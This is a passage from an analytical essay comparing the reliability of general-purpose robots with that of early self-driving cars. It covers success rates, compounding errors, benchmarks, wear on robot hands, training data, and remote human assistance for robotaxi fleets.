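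The most common measure of reliability is the share of attempts that succeed, which depends on the test. *Copper-Policy* (2026) trained a robot on 300 demonstrations each of folding a towel, placing a banana and stacking bowls, then gave it 50 attempts at each task. The robot scored 96.3% when a towel with a visible crease counted as half a success, and it fully succeeded in 142 of 150 attempts (94.7%). In some extra attempts, it grasped the banana only after someone had turned the banana toward a position used in the demonstrations.

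Success rates usually drop when the task changes. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), a set of tests for humanoids, the model that did best on new tasks had a success rate of 25.2% on them and 80.2% on tasks it had trained on. Results also vary between laboratories. In Physical Intelligence's own tests, its π0.5 model succeeded 83% of the time with familiar objects. *Foresight* (2026) tested π0.5 on a different arm, and it succeeded in 22% of 40 attempts at arranging objects, while a rival model managed 65%. *Foresight* was a study of how to detect failures, so it may have favored tasks on which robots often fail.

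Two other measures are closer to what a customer cares about. Throughput, the number of successful tasks per hour, falls when a robot is slow as well as when it fails. The intervention rate is how often a person has to help, and it is the nearest equivalent to the disengagement figures for cars.

### How errors add up over a chore

A chore is a series of steps, and one failed step can spoil it. If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a 50-step chore about 60% of the time (0.99^50). At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 95%.

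Retrying changes this a great deal. Suppose each attempt at a step fails with probability q, and the robot recovers from a share r of its failures. Then

chance of finishing n steps = (1 − q × (1 − r))^n

| Success on each attempt | Chore finished, no recovery | Recovers from half of failures | Recovers from 90% | Recovers from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% | 99.5% |
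| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% | 99.95% |

A robot that recovers from nine in ten failures cuts its uncorrected failures tenfold, as much as an extra nine of reliability would. This is the arithmetic behind Levine's point about correctable mistakes. Today's robots can recover from some mistakes. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes a robot that adjusts in mid-motion when it misses a package. Levine recalls a robot in 2024 that accidentally pulled two shirts out of a basket, untangled them, put one back and folded the other.

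But r may be low. The robot has to notice the failure and be able to undo it, and a second attempt will also fail if the cause remains, as when the robot is too weak to open a drawer. Retries also take time, and most failures in Physical Intelligence's box-assembly tests happened because the robot ran out of time.

The steps are not really independent either. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists compounding errors among the main obstacles to using learned robots. A small slip can leave the robot in a position its training never covered, which makes the next slip more likely. Agia's remedies include software that checks for inconsistent behaviour or stalled progress and raises an alarm before the task fails. This would increase r without improving the robot's basic skill.

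### Robots that repeat one job

Robots work best when they do a single job in a place set up for it. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a task-by-task review of the evidence for the research group Epoch AI, found that only simple manipulation in controlled settings, mainly warehouse picking, was in full commercial use. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows thousands of kinds of items and calls a person when it cannot handle one. Roboticists interviewed for the review put the reliability of such systems above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%.

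A robot from Dyna Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. It made about five bad folds, or one every five hours. Dyna's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% were good enough. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability.

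Physical Intelligence has tried harder tasks. Its paper *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns from practice as well as from demonstrations. People label each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes take over to correct the robot. A second network learns to estimate how close the robot is to finishing, and training favours actions that bring it closer. On the hardest tasks this roughly halved the failure rate, a gain of about a third of a nine. The robot succeeded at least 90% of the time at making espresso and folding T-shirts and shorts, and about 90% of the time at folding and labelling boxes. It did worse on button-up shirts. The box task alone required 960 practice attempts in each of two rounds, and people corrected the robot in over a third of them.

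The same model controlled the robot in the 13-hour espresso run, folded laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes at a chocolate factory for several days. These runs are good evidence that the robot can keep going, but we don't have failure counts for them. In the espresso run, a person gave the robot a new command about every five minutes, or roughly 150 times in all, though some of these commands were just drink orders that any customer would have to give.

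Results from paying customers' sites are more informative. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its models. Ultra's robot packed online orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when it needed help. Weave's robot folded clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and adding Weave's own data to the model's training halved interventions per load. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the laundry robot ran autonomously for 92% of its working time, so a person controlled it for nearly five minutes of every hour.

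The figures for humanoids in factories are less useful. Figure's robot loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, during a ten-month trial in 2025. BMW reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, and helped build more than 30,000 cars. BMW gives no error rate, and even a 1% rate would have meant about 900 mishandled parts. BMW also describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, which would total more than 2,100 hours over ten months, so the robot either was idle for much of the trial or did not work full shifts from the start. Salvador notes that BMW put up extra safety barriers and partitions around the robot.

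In a trial at Siemens's electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, a wheeled robot from the British company Humanoid moved containers from stacks to a conveyor for more than eight hours, at 60 moves an hour. Its success rate was above 90%, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026). If the rate was close to 90%, the robot failed about six times an hour, or some 50 times in the shift. It could have fixed some of these failures by trying again, and a worker could have fixed others. Figure's package sorter was about 95% accurate in an earlier, unedited one-hour video, but Rivière and Denain estimate that it was four times slower than an average worker.

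Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wider range of jobs, including one in Utah where a wheel loader with nobody inside fills a dump truck. One start-up took four days to train a robot to smooth the edges of parts for its own arms. The examples show that companies can adapt a general model to a new job quickly, but the announcement gives no success rates for these jobs.

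### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The most relevant tests of a general-purpose robot are in places where it has not trained. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes and tested it in others. Rivière and Denain report that it tidied bedrooms almost as well as a version trained in the test homes, though it often failed on the first try. With unfamiliar objects, π0.5 followed instructions 94% of the time, compared with 33% for a version trained without data from robots in many other homes.

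Figure's September 2026 test in 30 unfamiliar homes was larger and stricter. The company rented the houses in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robots had practised the three chores elsewhere, but Figure checked that the toys, towels and bedding were new to the model. To pass the tidying test, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. Any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure.

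The 56% success rate came from 237 successes in 420 trials, as 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports. If the trials were independent, the true success rate would probably be between 52% and 61%, but trials in the same house share lighting, furniture and floor, so the real uncertainty is larger. Figure's previous model had about the same success rate at a single site where it had trained. The new model therefore copes much better with new places, but it is no more reliable there than the old model was at its training site.

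The all-or-nothing scoring makes the robots look less skilled than they are. A robot that puts away each toy correctly 96% of the time will put away all 14 only 56% of the time. In Figure's demonstration, a robot missed the last item on the floor and recovered by trying again from another angle, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). It tidied the room in about a minute and a half, while another robot took more than five minutes on four towels.

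Figure ran these trials itself. Independent researchers have mostly tested robots in laboratories and simulators, where they usually get lower scores.

### The newest benchmarks

On 1 December 2026, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* reported that a model from the Chinese company Manifold AI had taken first place on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, with a 36% success rate, ahead of models from Nvidia, OpenAI and Physical Intelligence. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), another simulated test, none of five general-purpose robot models exceeded a 30% success rate on any task. They never succeeded when the object they needed was inside a container, and they could not keep track of objects that had gone out of view.

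Those last failures are a problem for Levine's argument, which relies on common sense to keep robots out of trouble. The five models also failed in similar ways despite their different designs, so competing robots may fail in the same homes. However, the test did not include the general AI models that now lead in robot control.

Playground, which evaluates robot software, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Both are language models that control robots by writing code, and both outrank every model built specifically for robots. In a test with real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Those figures appear to include failed attempts, so each attempt would take about three minutes and cost about $12.

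Progress has been very fast. According to Playground, the best model's odds of outscoring π0, the leading model of October 2024, grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and then more than ninefold in the next three months. Over the same three months, the share of tasks on five older benchmarks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. Playground calculates that the top model will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks if this pace lasts another year, but only about a quarter if progress returns to its average pace of the past two years.

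Two models released eight days apart account for most of the recent jump, so the faster forecast depends heavily on them. Google DeepMind's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, gained much less over its predecessor. But the history of self-driving cars gives no reason to expect a sudden gain from general AI models, and such a gain could make the success rates from early 2026 obsolete within months.

### Compared with early driverless cars

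The table shows these results as failures per hour of work, assuming that each attempt with boxes or T-shirts takes the full time allowed and that cars average 25 miles an hour.

| Machine | Basis of the estimate | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna's robot, napkins | 99.4% of 850 in 24 hours | 0.2 |
| Physical Intelligence's robot, boxes | About 90%, ten-minute limit | 0.6 |
| Physical Intelligence's robot, T-shirts and shorts | 95%, 200-second limit | 0.9 |
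| Humanoid's robot at Siemens | Above 90%, 60 moves an hour | Up to about 6 |
| Figure's robots in unfamiliar homes | 56%, 1.5 to 5 minutes per trial | 5 to 17 |
| Best language model, hardest real-robot tasks | 10%, about 3 minutes per attempt | 18 |
| Google's test cars, 2015 | 1,200 miles per disengagement | 0.02 |
| Waymo's test cars, 2020 | 30,000 miles per disengagement | 0.0008 |

By this measure, Figure's robots in unfamiliar homes fail roughly 250 to 800 times as often as Google's cars did in 2015, a gap of two to three nines. The laundromat robot's 92% autonomy is slightly below that of Dickmanns's Mercedes, which drove itself about 95% of the way to Denmark in 1995.

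The comparison is rough. A safety driver often takes over before anything has gone wrong, when the car might have coped alone, but a robot's failure usually means that it did not finish the job even after retrying. Google's cars also had an easier test than a robot in an unfamiliar house, because they drove on roads the company had mapped. Finally, companies choose which robot trials to publish, whereas California required reports from every company testing self-driving cars there.

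We also can't judge from a failure rate alone whether a machine is ready for service. A warehouse arm that makes 300 picks an hour with 99.9% success fails about once every three hours, roughly 15 times as often as Google's cars needed help in 2015. Yet such arms are in routine use, because a worker can pick up the item when the arm fails. Premise 3 is therefore already out of date for warehouse picking and towel folding in commercial laundries.

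The comparison with self-driving cars still holds for general-purpose robots, and may be generous to them. Each of Google's ten routes in 2010 required a car to drive about 100 miles without help, which takes four hours at 25 miles an hour. A robot that failed as often as Dyna's napkin folder would work for four hours without failing in over 40% of attempts. One that failed five times an hour, the low end of the estimate for Figure's robots, would manage it about twice in a billion attempts. If the ten routes mark the start of the driving lag, the lag for household robots has not yet begun.

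## Where manipulation is harder than driving

In 2026, Plappert listed reasons why manipulation is harder than driving, covering the task, the environment, the physics, the hardware and the data. If he is right, premise 4, that manipulation is no easier than driving, is an understatement. But a difference can make manipulation harder for engineers without lengthening the lag, so each reason needs checking.

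### One job or thousands

A self-driving car only has to reach an address safely and legally, while a household robot has thousands of different jobs. Many of these have no fixed standard of success, since a room that one family calls tidy may look half finished to another. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks describes a "humanoid Olympics" proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson, with fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do. One is to hang up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button. Another is for the robot to clean peanut butter off its own hand.

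Engineers don't have to solve each chore from scratch. Levine told The Peterman Pod that a model trained on many tasks should do each one better than a model trained on that task alone, as happened with general language models and translation. At Physical Intelligence, a model folded a T-shirt with a type of robot arm even though its training data had no examples of that arm folding one. The model first generated a picture of the next stage of folding, then the movements to reach it.

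Testing is harder to share between chores. By the rule of three, a robot has to do a chore about 3,000 times in a row without failing to show that it is 99.9% reliable. Testing 1,000 five-minute chores this way would take 250,000 hours, or about a month for 1,000 robots working eight hours a day. But a single five-minute chore that requires 99.9999% reliability, such as carrying hot meals past children, would take as long to test as all 1,000 harmless ones.

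### Streets and homes

Roads have painted lanes, signs and traffic laws, and Waymo maps them before it launches, whereas kitchen drawers aren't standardised. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* concludes that humanoids have a harder job than cars because homes, outdoor spaces and construction sites vary far more than highways. *Beyond the CES hype* (Corso, 2026) adds that every household has its own habits. A robot that learned them might have to send a company private data about when the family eats and how its members argue.

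Even stairs and doors still cause trouble for humanoid robots. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics whether the company's robot, Digit, could handle any staircase or doorway. "Not reliably," he said. Scott Kuindersma, who recently left Boston Dynamics, gave a similar answer about its humanoid, Atlas.

On the other hand, a household robot can practise in the same kitchen every day and learn where the plates go, while Waymo's cars have to handle more than 1,800 square miles. A home also has few fast-moving strangers whose movements the robot must predict. Figure's newest model did about as well in unfamiliar homes as its predecessor did at a site where it had trained, so better training can overcome at least some of the variety between homes.

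### Making contact

Apart from keeping its tyres on the road, a car mostly has to avoid touching things. A robot has to touch things to do its job, and a tiny error can then make it fail. Suppose two fingers hold a glass by its sides. The glass stays up only if friction can support its weight:

2μN ≥ mg

Here N is the force from each finger, μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the mass of the glass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 400-gram glass with a μ of 0.5 needs about 4 newtons from each finger. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, it needs almost 10 newtons, enough that it might crush a paper cup. A camera cannot measure the friction or the force, and the fingers often block its view of the contact. Cloth, food and cables also change shape as the robot handles them.

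Roboticists have known for more than 40 years how to make an arm press gently. They program it to behave as if a spring connected it to its target position, so that the force equals the spring's stiffness times the distance from the target. Suppose a robot is writing on a whiteboard that is one centimetre closer than planned. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the pen presses with one extra newton, but with a stiffness of 10,000, it presses with 100 extra newtons and ruins the tip. Kuindersma told Quanta that the spring should be soft towards the board and stiff along its surface, so that the letters come out straight. But this method requires detailed knowledge of the robot, the surroundings and the task, which a general-purpose robot often won't have.

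VLAs mostly avoid the problem by learning positions instead of forces. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, said her team had been surprised by how much robots could do this way. Moving slowly helps because the robot can correct its position before the force builds up. This is partly why Atlas dances quickly but handles car parts slowly.

### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

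Figure and Tesla both decided to train their robots on video of people doing chores. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while doing tasks like folding T-shirts. In September 2025, Brooks argued that humanoids trained this way would not become dexterous.

Supporters of this approach point to the success of end-to-end learning in speech recognition, image labelling and language. Brooks replies that in all three cases, engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech systems, for example, cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. Telephone engineers developed these techniques, having worked out what a listener needs to understand a distant speaker. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. A video shows how fingers move but not what they feel, so it leaves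 out much of the information people use to guide their fingers.

People rely heavily on touch when they handle objects. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

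But she did light the match, so the experiment shows that people can do the task without fingertip touch, only much more slowly. Unlike a robot trained only on video, she could also still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, and had a lifetime of experience with touch.

Remotely controlled robots provide similar evidence. Eric Jang (2020) recalled that PR2, a two-armed research robot, tidied a room under human control in 2008. Understanding AI reports that Tesla's Optimus served drinks in 2024, apparently also under human control. Operators of such robots usually feel little of what the hands touch. Holson notes that folding towels needs no sense of touch either, because the robot can see its grip and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Touch probably matters much more for handling matches and buttons than for towels and pillows.

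Levine answers the doubts about video differently. He suggests that video may become more useful once a model has enough physical experience to relate it to. A project by one of his colleagues added human video to models that had already trained on robot data. A model with little robot data represented human and robot versions of the same task quite differently. A model with data from many robots grouped them by task, whether a person or a robot was doing it. Even then, the video doesn't record how hard the person was squeezing.

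Companies are also adding touch sensors. Figure's Helix 02 uses them in its fingertips, so Brooks's description of the company is partly out of date. Honda has built a hand with 288 channels of touch sensing and a force sensor in each fingertip. *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (2025) describes a hand with sensors over 70% of its surface that can resolve details of 0.1 millimetres. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* reports that 1X's new hands have a pressure-sensing skin. 1X says the hands can pick coins from a wallet and plug in a USB-C charger. It also makes the strong claim that they match or exceed people at fine manipulation, but gives no success rates.

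Brooks is probably right that all-purpose robots will need to sense and control force, and Kuindersma, Hurst and Parada accept that today's workarounds are not enough. But most of the experts Quanta interviewed expect better sensors, hands and software to solve the problem without a breakthrough in materials. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployable robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Even if he is right, robots could do a lot of useful work by then, because many jobs need far less dexterity than a human hand has.

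### Hands that wear out

Developers of self-driving cars could start with a working vehicle. Stanley was a Volkswagen, and Waymo's first driverless service used minivans. Makers of dexterous robots have to develop the hand and the software together. Brooks says the most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s, because nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry.

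The durability figures support him. Dong Qinpeng, who leads robot development at the warehouse-automation company Geek+, told Yicai (2026, *人形机器人的寿命短板*) that a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, while hands from leading Chinese makers last for 300,000 to 500,000. At that rate the hands, which are relatively simple, would wear out in one to two months. Another robot company told Yicai that a cheap hand from Inspire Robots broke after lifting five-kilogram loads about 50 times. Inspire called this an extreme case and said its hands last for up to a million cycles in tests under load.

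More complex hands cost much more. Zhang Zhengtao, who chairs a Chinese company that makes them, told National Business Daily (2026) that a hand with many joints and touch sensors costs from about 100,000 yuan ($15,000) to several hundred thousand yuan, and lasts from a few weeks to three months in continuous industrial work. Replacing a $15,000 hand every two months would cost about $90,000 a year, more than most factory workers earn. Zhang was promoting a hand with tendons that take three minutes to replace, so he had a reason to emphasise the problem.

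The table compares these figures with Honda's tests and with the figures 1X published for its new wrist, as reported in humanoid.guide's *NEO Gets New Hands*. The comparison is rough because the loads and movements differ.

| Part | Reported life in cycles | Days at 10,000 cycles a day |
|---|---|---|
| Leading Chinese hands, according to Geek+ | 300,000 to 500,000 | 30 to 50 |
| Honda's hand | More than 450,000 | More than 45 |
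| Inspire's hands, best result under load | Up to 1 million | Up to 100 |
| 1X's wrist, under load | More than 2 million | More than 200 |

Other parts wear out too. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the forearm failed most often. gmt8press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025) reports that humanoids the carmaker XPeng tested wore out quickly when tightening screws.

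Homes put less wear on a robot's hands because there is less to pick up. At 1,000 grasps a day, Dong's figures imply that a hand would last 300 to 500 days. But household objects are often wet, hot or sharp. In the manual for two of its hands, AgiBot (2026), a Chinese robot company, forbids gripping anything too hot, sharp or rough, and warns against contact with water or dust without protection. A robot using these hands unprotected could fold laundry but not wash dishes. The hands have a six-month warranty.

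Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, thinks people who blame the hardware are "making excuses", since today's robots are very capable when a person controls them. Their performance under human control is good evidence of what a hand can do in an afternoon, but not of how it will work after 300,000 grasps. Nathan Lepora of the University of Bristol agrees that control is the harder problem. He says in humanoid.guide's *China’s humanoid robot hands race targets useful manipulation* that the challenge of making the hands "is getting solved now".

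Wang (2026) reports in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* that competition in China is lowering the price of robot hands, but that makers still have to prove their hands can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost. Many companies avoid the problem by using simpler hands. Geek+ chose three fingers, which leave more room for sturdy motors and cables. Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?* reports that Agility's customers care more about strength and durability than humanlike fingers, and that a simple gripper has suited them best so far. Hands that wear out quickly are therefore likely to delay robots that need five fingers, but not robots in general.

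### Where the data comes from

People drive anyway, so a carmaker can fit cameras to the cars it sells and record its customers' driving without paying them. A robot that cannot yet do anything useful has no customers, so its maker cannot collect data this way.

This advantage mattered less for self-driving cars than one might expect. Tesla gathers data from its customers' cars, while Waymo paid safety drivers to test its own fleet, and Waymo is far ahead in driverless service. The companies also use different sensors and maps, so the gap can't be attributed to data alone, but Waymo shows that a developer can succeed by paying for its data. Robot makers also have to pay for data, and they are starting with very little of it.

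Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at Berkeley, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of experience. Goldberg remarks that at this rate a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. But the rate won't stay constant, and if companies collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount annually, they would close the gap in 17 years. Nobody knows whether robots need that much data. They may need less because they start from models already trained on text and images.

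Companies are trying several ways to get more:

- **Teleoperation** records the camera images and the exact motor positions together, but a person has to guide every movement. 1X employs operators who control robots in customers' homes and record new tasks. It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* considers the loss of privacy minor compared with hiring a cleaner.
- **Video** is plentiful. YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of it, by Goldberg's estimate, but software struggles to recover precise finger movements in three dimensions from a flat image.
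- **Worn sensors** can capture more than video. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand attached about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers control the robot's fingers, which record touch, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints.
- **Simulation** works well for walking and backflips. It is unreliable for manipulation because friction depends on microscopic details of the surface, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it.

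Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that are already earning money. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. He recommends combining learned models with traditional engineering to make such machines reliable enough to sell. But data from commercial robots has limited variety. Levine notes that a robot arm in a car factory might make a million welds a month and still learn nothing except welding. Package sorting is more varied than welding, but much less varied than cooking.

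### Where robots have it easier

Robots also have some advantages over cars. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels 29 metres every second, so its software has to react almost immediately. A robot at a table can usually pause to work out its next move. The language models that now lead in robot control take about three minutes per attempt at the hardest tasks, which is too slow for driving. Pausing doesn't help when a pan is boiling over, though, and a two-legged robot has to keep balancing while it computes.

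A company can also choose where its robot works and what it does there, so the robot can be useful once it has learned to load a single machine. A robotaxi must handle nearly every street in its service area from the first day, because passengers choose the destination.

Even one job can be harder for a robot than it looks. AgiBot expected an easy start when it sent its G2 robot to a Longcheer tablet factory in December 2025, but Yicai reports that the company then found and fixed dozens of software, hardware and communications problems. The robot has since worked for 140 hours on a Longcheer production line with a 99.9% success rate, according to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*. AgiBot took months to reach that level, whereas Waymo needed years to make its cars reliable enough for one group of suburbs.

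Levine doubts that a narrow start avoids the hard cases for long. His example is the failed plan to guide cars with magnetic sensors along highways. Even if the sensors had been enough 99% of the time, he says, the cars would still have had to deal with the other 1%. In his account, the field made progress when Waymo took on the messy streets of San Francisco. He expects robots doing manipulation to face hard cases too, as soon as they go even a little beyond a fully structured factory.

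This is Levine's recollection, and it leaves out Waymo's earlier years in the Phoenix suburbs. Goldberg cites Waymo for the opposite lesson, that a company should start with a specific task and expand from there.

Whether a narrow start works depends on how much of the robot's surroundings the company controls. The magnets let a car locate its lane, but they didn't keep people or rubbish off the road. A factory can fence off its robot and decide which parts reach it, so the robot meets far fewer kinds of situation. Premise 4 is therefore weak for factory work. It is much stronger for homes, even if the robot has only one chore, because the family decides what goes into the laundry basket. A company that starts in factories can earn money early, but its robots will still have to learn to handle most of the surprises in a home.

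## Remote human help behind robotaxis and robots

A machine that cannot handle an unexpected situation may still finish the job if a person helps it remotely. Robotaxi companies have relied on remote helpers since they stopped putting a person in the driver's seat, but said little about them until February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent questions to seven developers of self-driving vehicles. In their published replies, Aurora (2026) and the six others explained how the help works, but not how often their vehicles need it.

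### How a robotaxi gets help

Suppose a Waymo car reaches a construction site where the cones are in an odd pattern, and its software can't tell which lane they close. The car sends a request, and Waymo's system passes it to an available human agent certified for that kind of problem. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. The agent then answers a question, such as which lane the cones close, or suggests a path.

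The software checks the suggestion against the current scene and can follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's example videos, the car waits before taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. The software also keeps working on the problem while the request is open, and Waymo said in its reply to Markey that the software usually finds the answer before the agent does. An exchange typically lasts seconds, after which the agent returns to a pool to wait for the next request instead of watching a particular car.

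If no remote assistant responds, the vehicle is supposed to stay safe on its own. Aurora's trucks, for example, would pull off the freeway. Remote assistance therefore mainly determines whether the vehicle finishes its trip, not whether it avoids an imminent collision.

Tesla also allows teleoperation. Its remote staff can take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. In its reply, Tesla describes this as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets an agent move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

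Some problems need a person on the spot. If a passenger leaves a door open, for example, the car cannot drive off, and a remote agent cannot close the door. Brooks describes an app called Honk, through which Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to fix such problems. Tow-truck operators use the same app to find cars with more serious faults.

### What the companies disclosed

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff intervene. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet that then had 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in the Philippines. The US agents include a team that handles collisions, police and towing.

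Markey objected to the overseas staff, partly because of the delay in the connection. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds when the centre is abroad. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

An extra tenth of a second of delay hardly matters when the agent takes several seconds to answer a question about cones, but it would matter a great deal in teleoperation. Sending a picture to an operator in the Philippines and getting a command back takes half a second. A car at 65 mph travels about 15 metres in that time, not counting the operator's reaction time.

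A wrong answer from a remote agent is a more serious danger than a slow one. Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore unsafe advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an agent gave it incorrect information. The software can check whether a suggested path is clear of obstacles, but it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer about what a scene means, because it requests help when its own interpretation is uncertain.

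California publishes the data closest to the missing intervention rate. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the state in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about four per 100 rides. A car averaging 25 miles an hour would make one such stop about every eight hours.

The count probably follows the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 30 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The minimum is two minutes for events that companies must report individually. If so, the figure leaves out shorter stops, advice given to moving cars and requests that the software resolved. It may also include some unnecessary help, because, as Waymo has pointed out, nobody can be sure whether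 the car would have resumed driving on its own without reviewing the stop.

In 2020, Waymo's test cars drove about 30,000 miles per disengagement. By the partial count above, its driverless cars now stop for remote help about once every 200 miles. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a safety driver takes over to prevent an error or danger, whereas a stopped car often needs only a hint. But a forecaster who looks only at disengagements will underestimate how much human help a commercial service uses.

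### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of busy agents follows from three quantities:

busy agents = machines × requests per machine per hour × hours per request

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each needing one minute of help every two hours, would keep an average of 1,000 × 0.5 × 1/60, or 8.3, agents busy. The company needs more than that on duty because requests sometimes bunch together by chance. If requests arrive independently, a reasonable margin is twice the square root of the average, which brings the total to 15 agents. A fleet 100 times as large would keep 833 agents busy and need about 891, so the margin would fall from roughly 70% of the average to 7%. Large fleets therefore need fewer agents per car even if the software never improves.

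Cruise's staffing in 2023 fits the formula. Cruise said that year that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time and that it had about one agent for every 15 to 20 cars, so an agent would be busy between 30 and 80% of the time. The New York Times reported 1.5 workers per car, but that figure covered the whole operations staff.

Waymo's staffing is harder to explain from its published stops. In February its fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. At California's later rate of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, that would produce about 117 stops an hour for 70 agents, fewer than two each. If each stop took two minutes of an agent's time, four agents could handle them all. The other 66 can't all be spare capacity. Agents also check whether cars are clean or occupied, deal with collisions and answer requests that never become reportable stops, so the published stops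 are probably a small part of their work.

The agents nevertheless cost little per ride. Even if Waymo paid $30 an hour for each agent, keeping 70 on duty around the clock would cost about $350,000 a week, or 88 cents for each of the 400,000 weekly rides. Brooks predicts that the human intervention rate will determine whether robotaxis are profitable. Agents' pay alone seems too small to determine that, but stuck cars also cost money in roadside crews and lost rides.

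### When the whole fleet needs help at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo designed its cars to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a human agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the reply. The company had introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was small.

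In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for remote help far exceeded their usual number, replies slowed down, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so the software could handle them without help most of the time.

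Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they apparently needed outside help, though ordinary congestion caused some of them. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, refers to about 1,500 stalled vehicles, probably confusing stops with cars. It also mentions reports that emergency workers waited up to 53 minutes for help from the companies.

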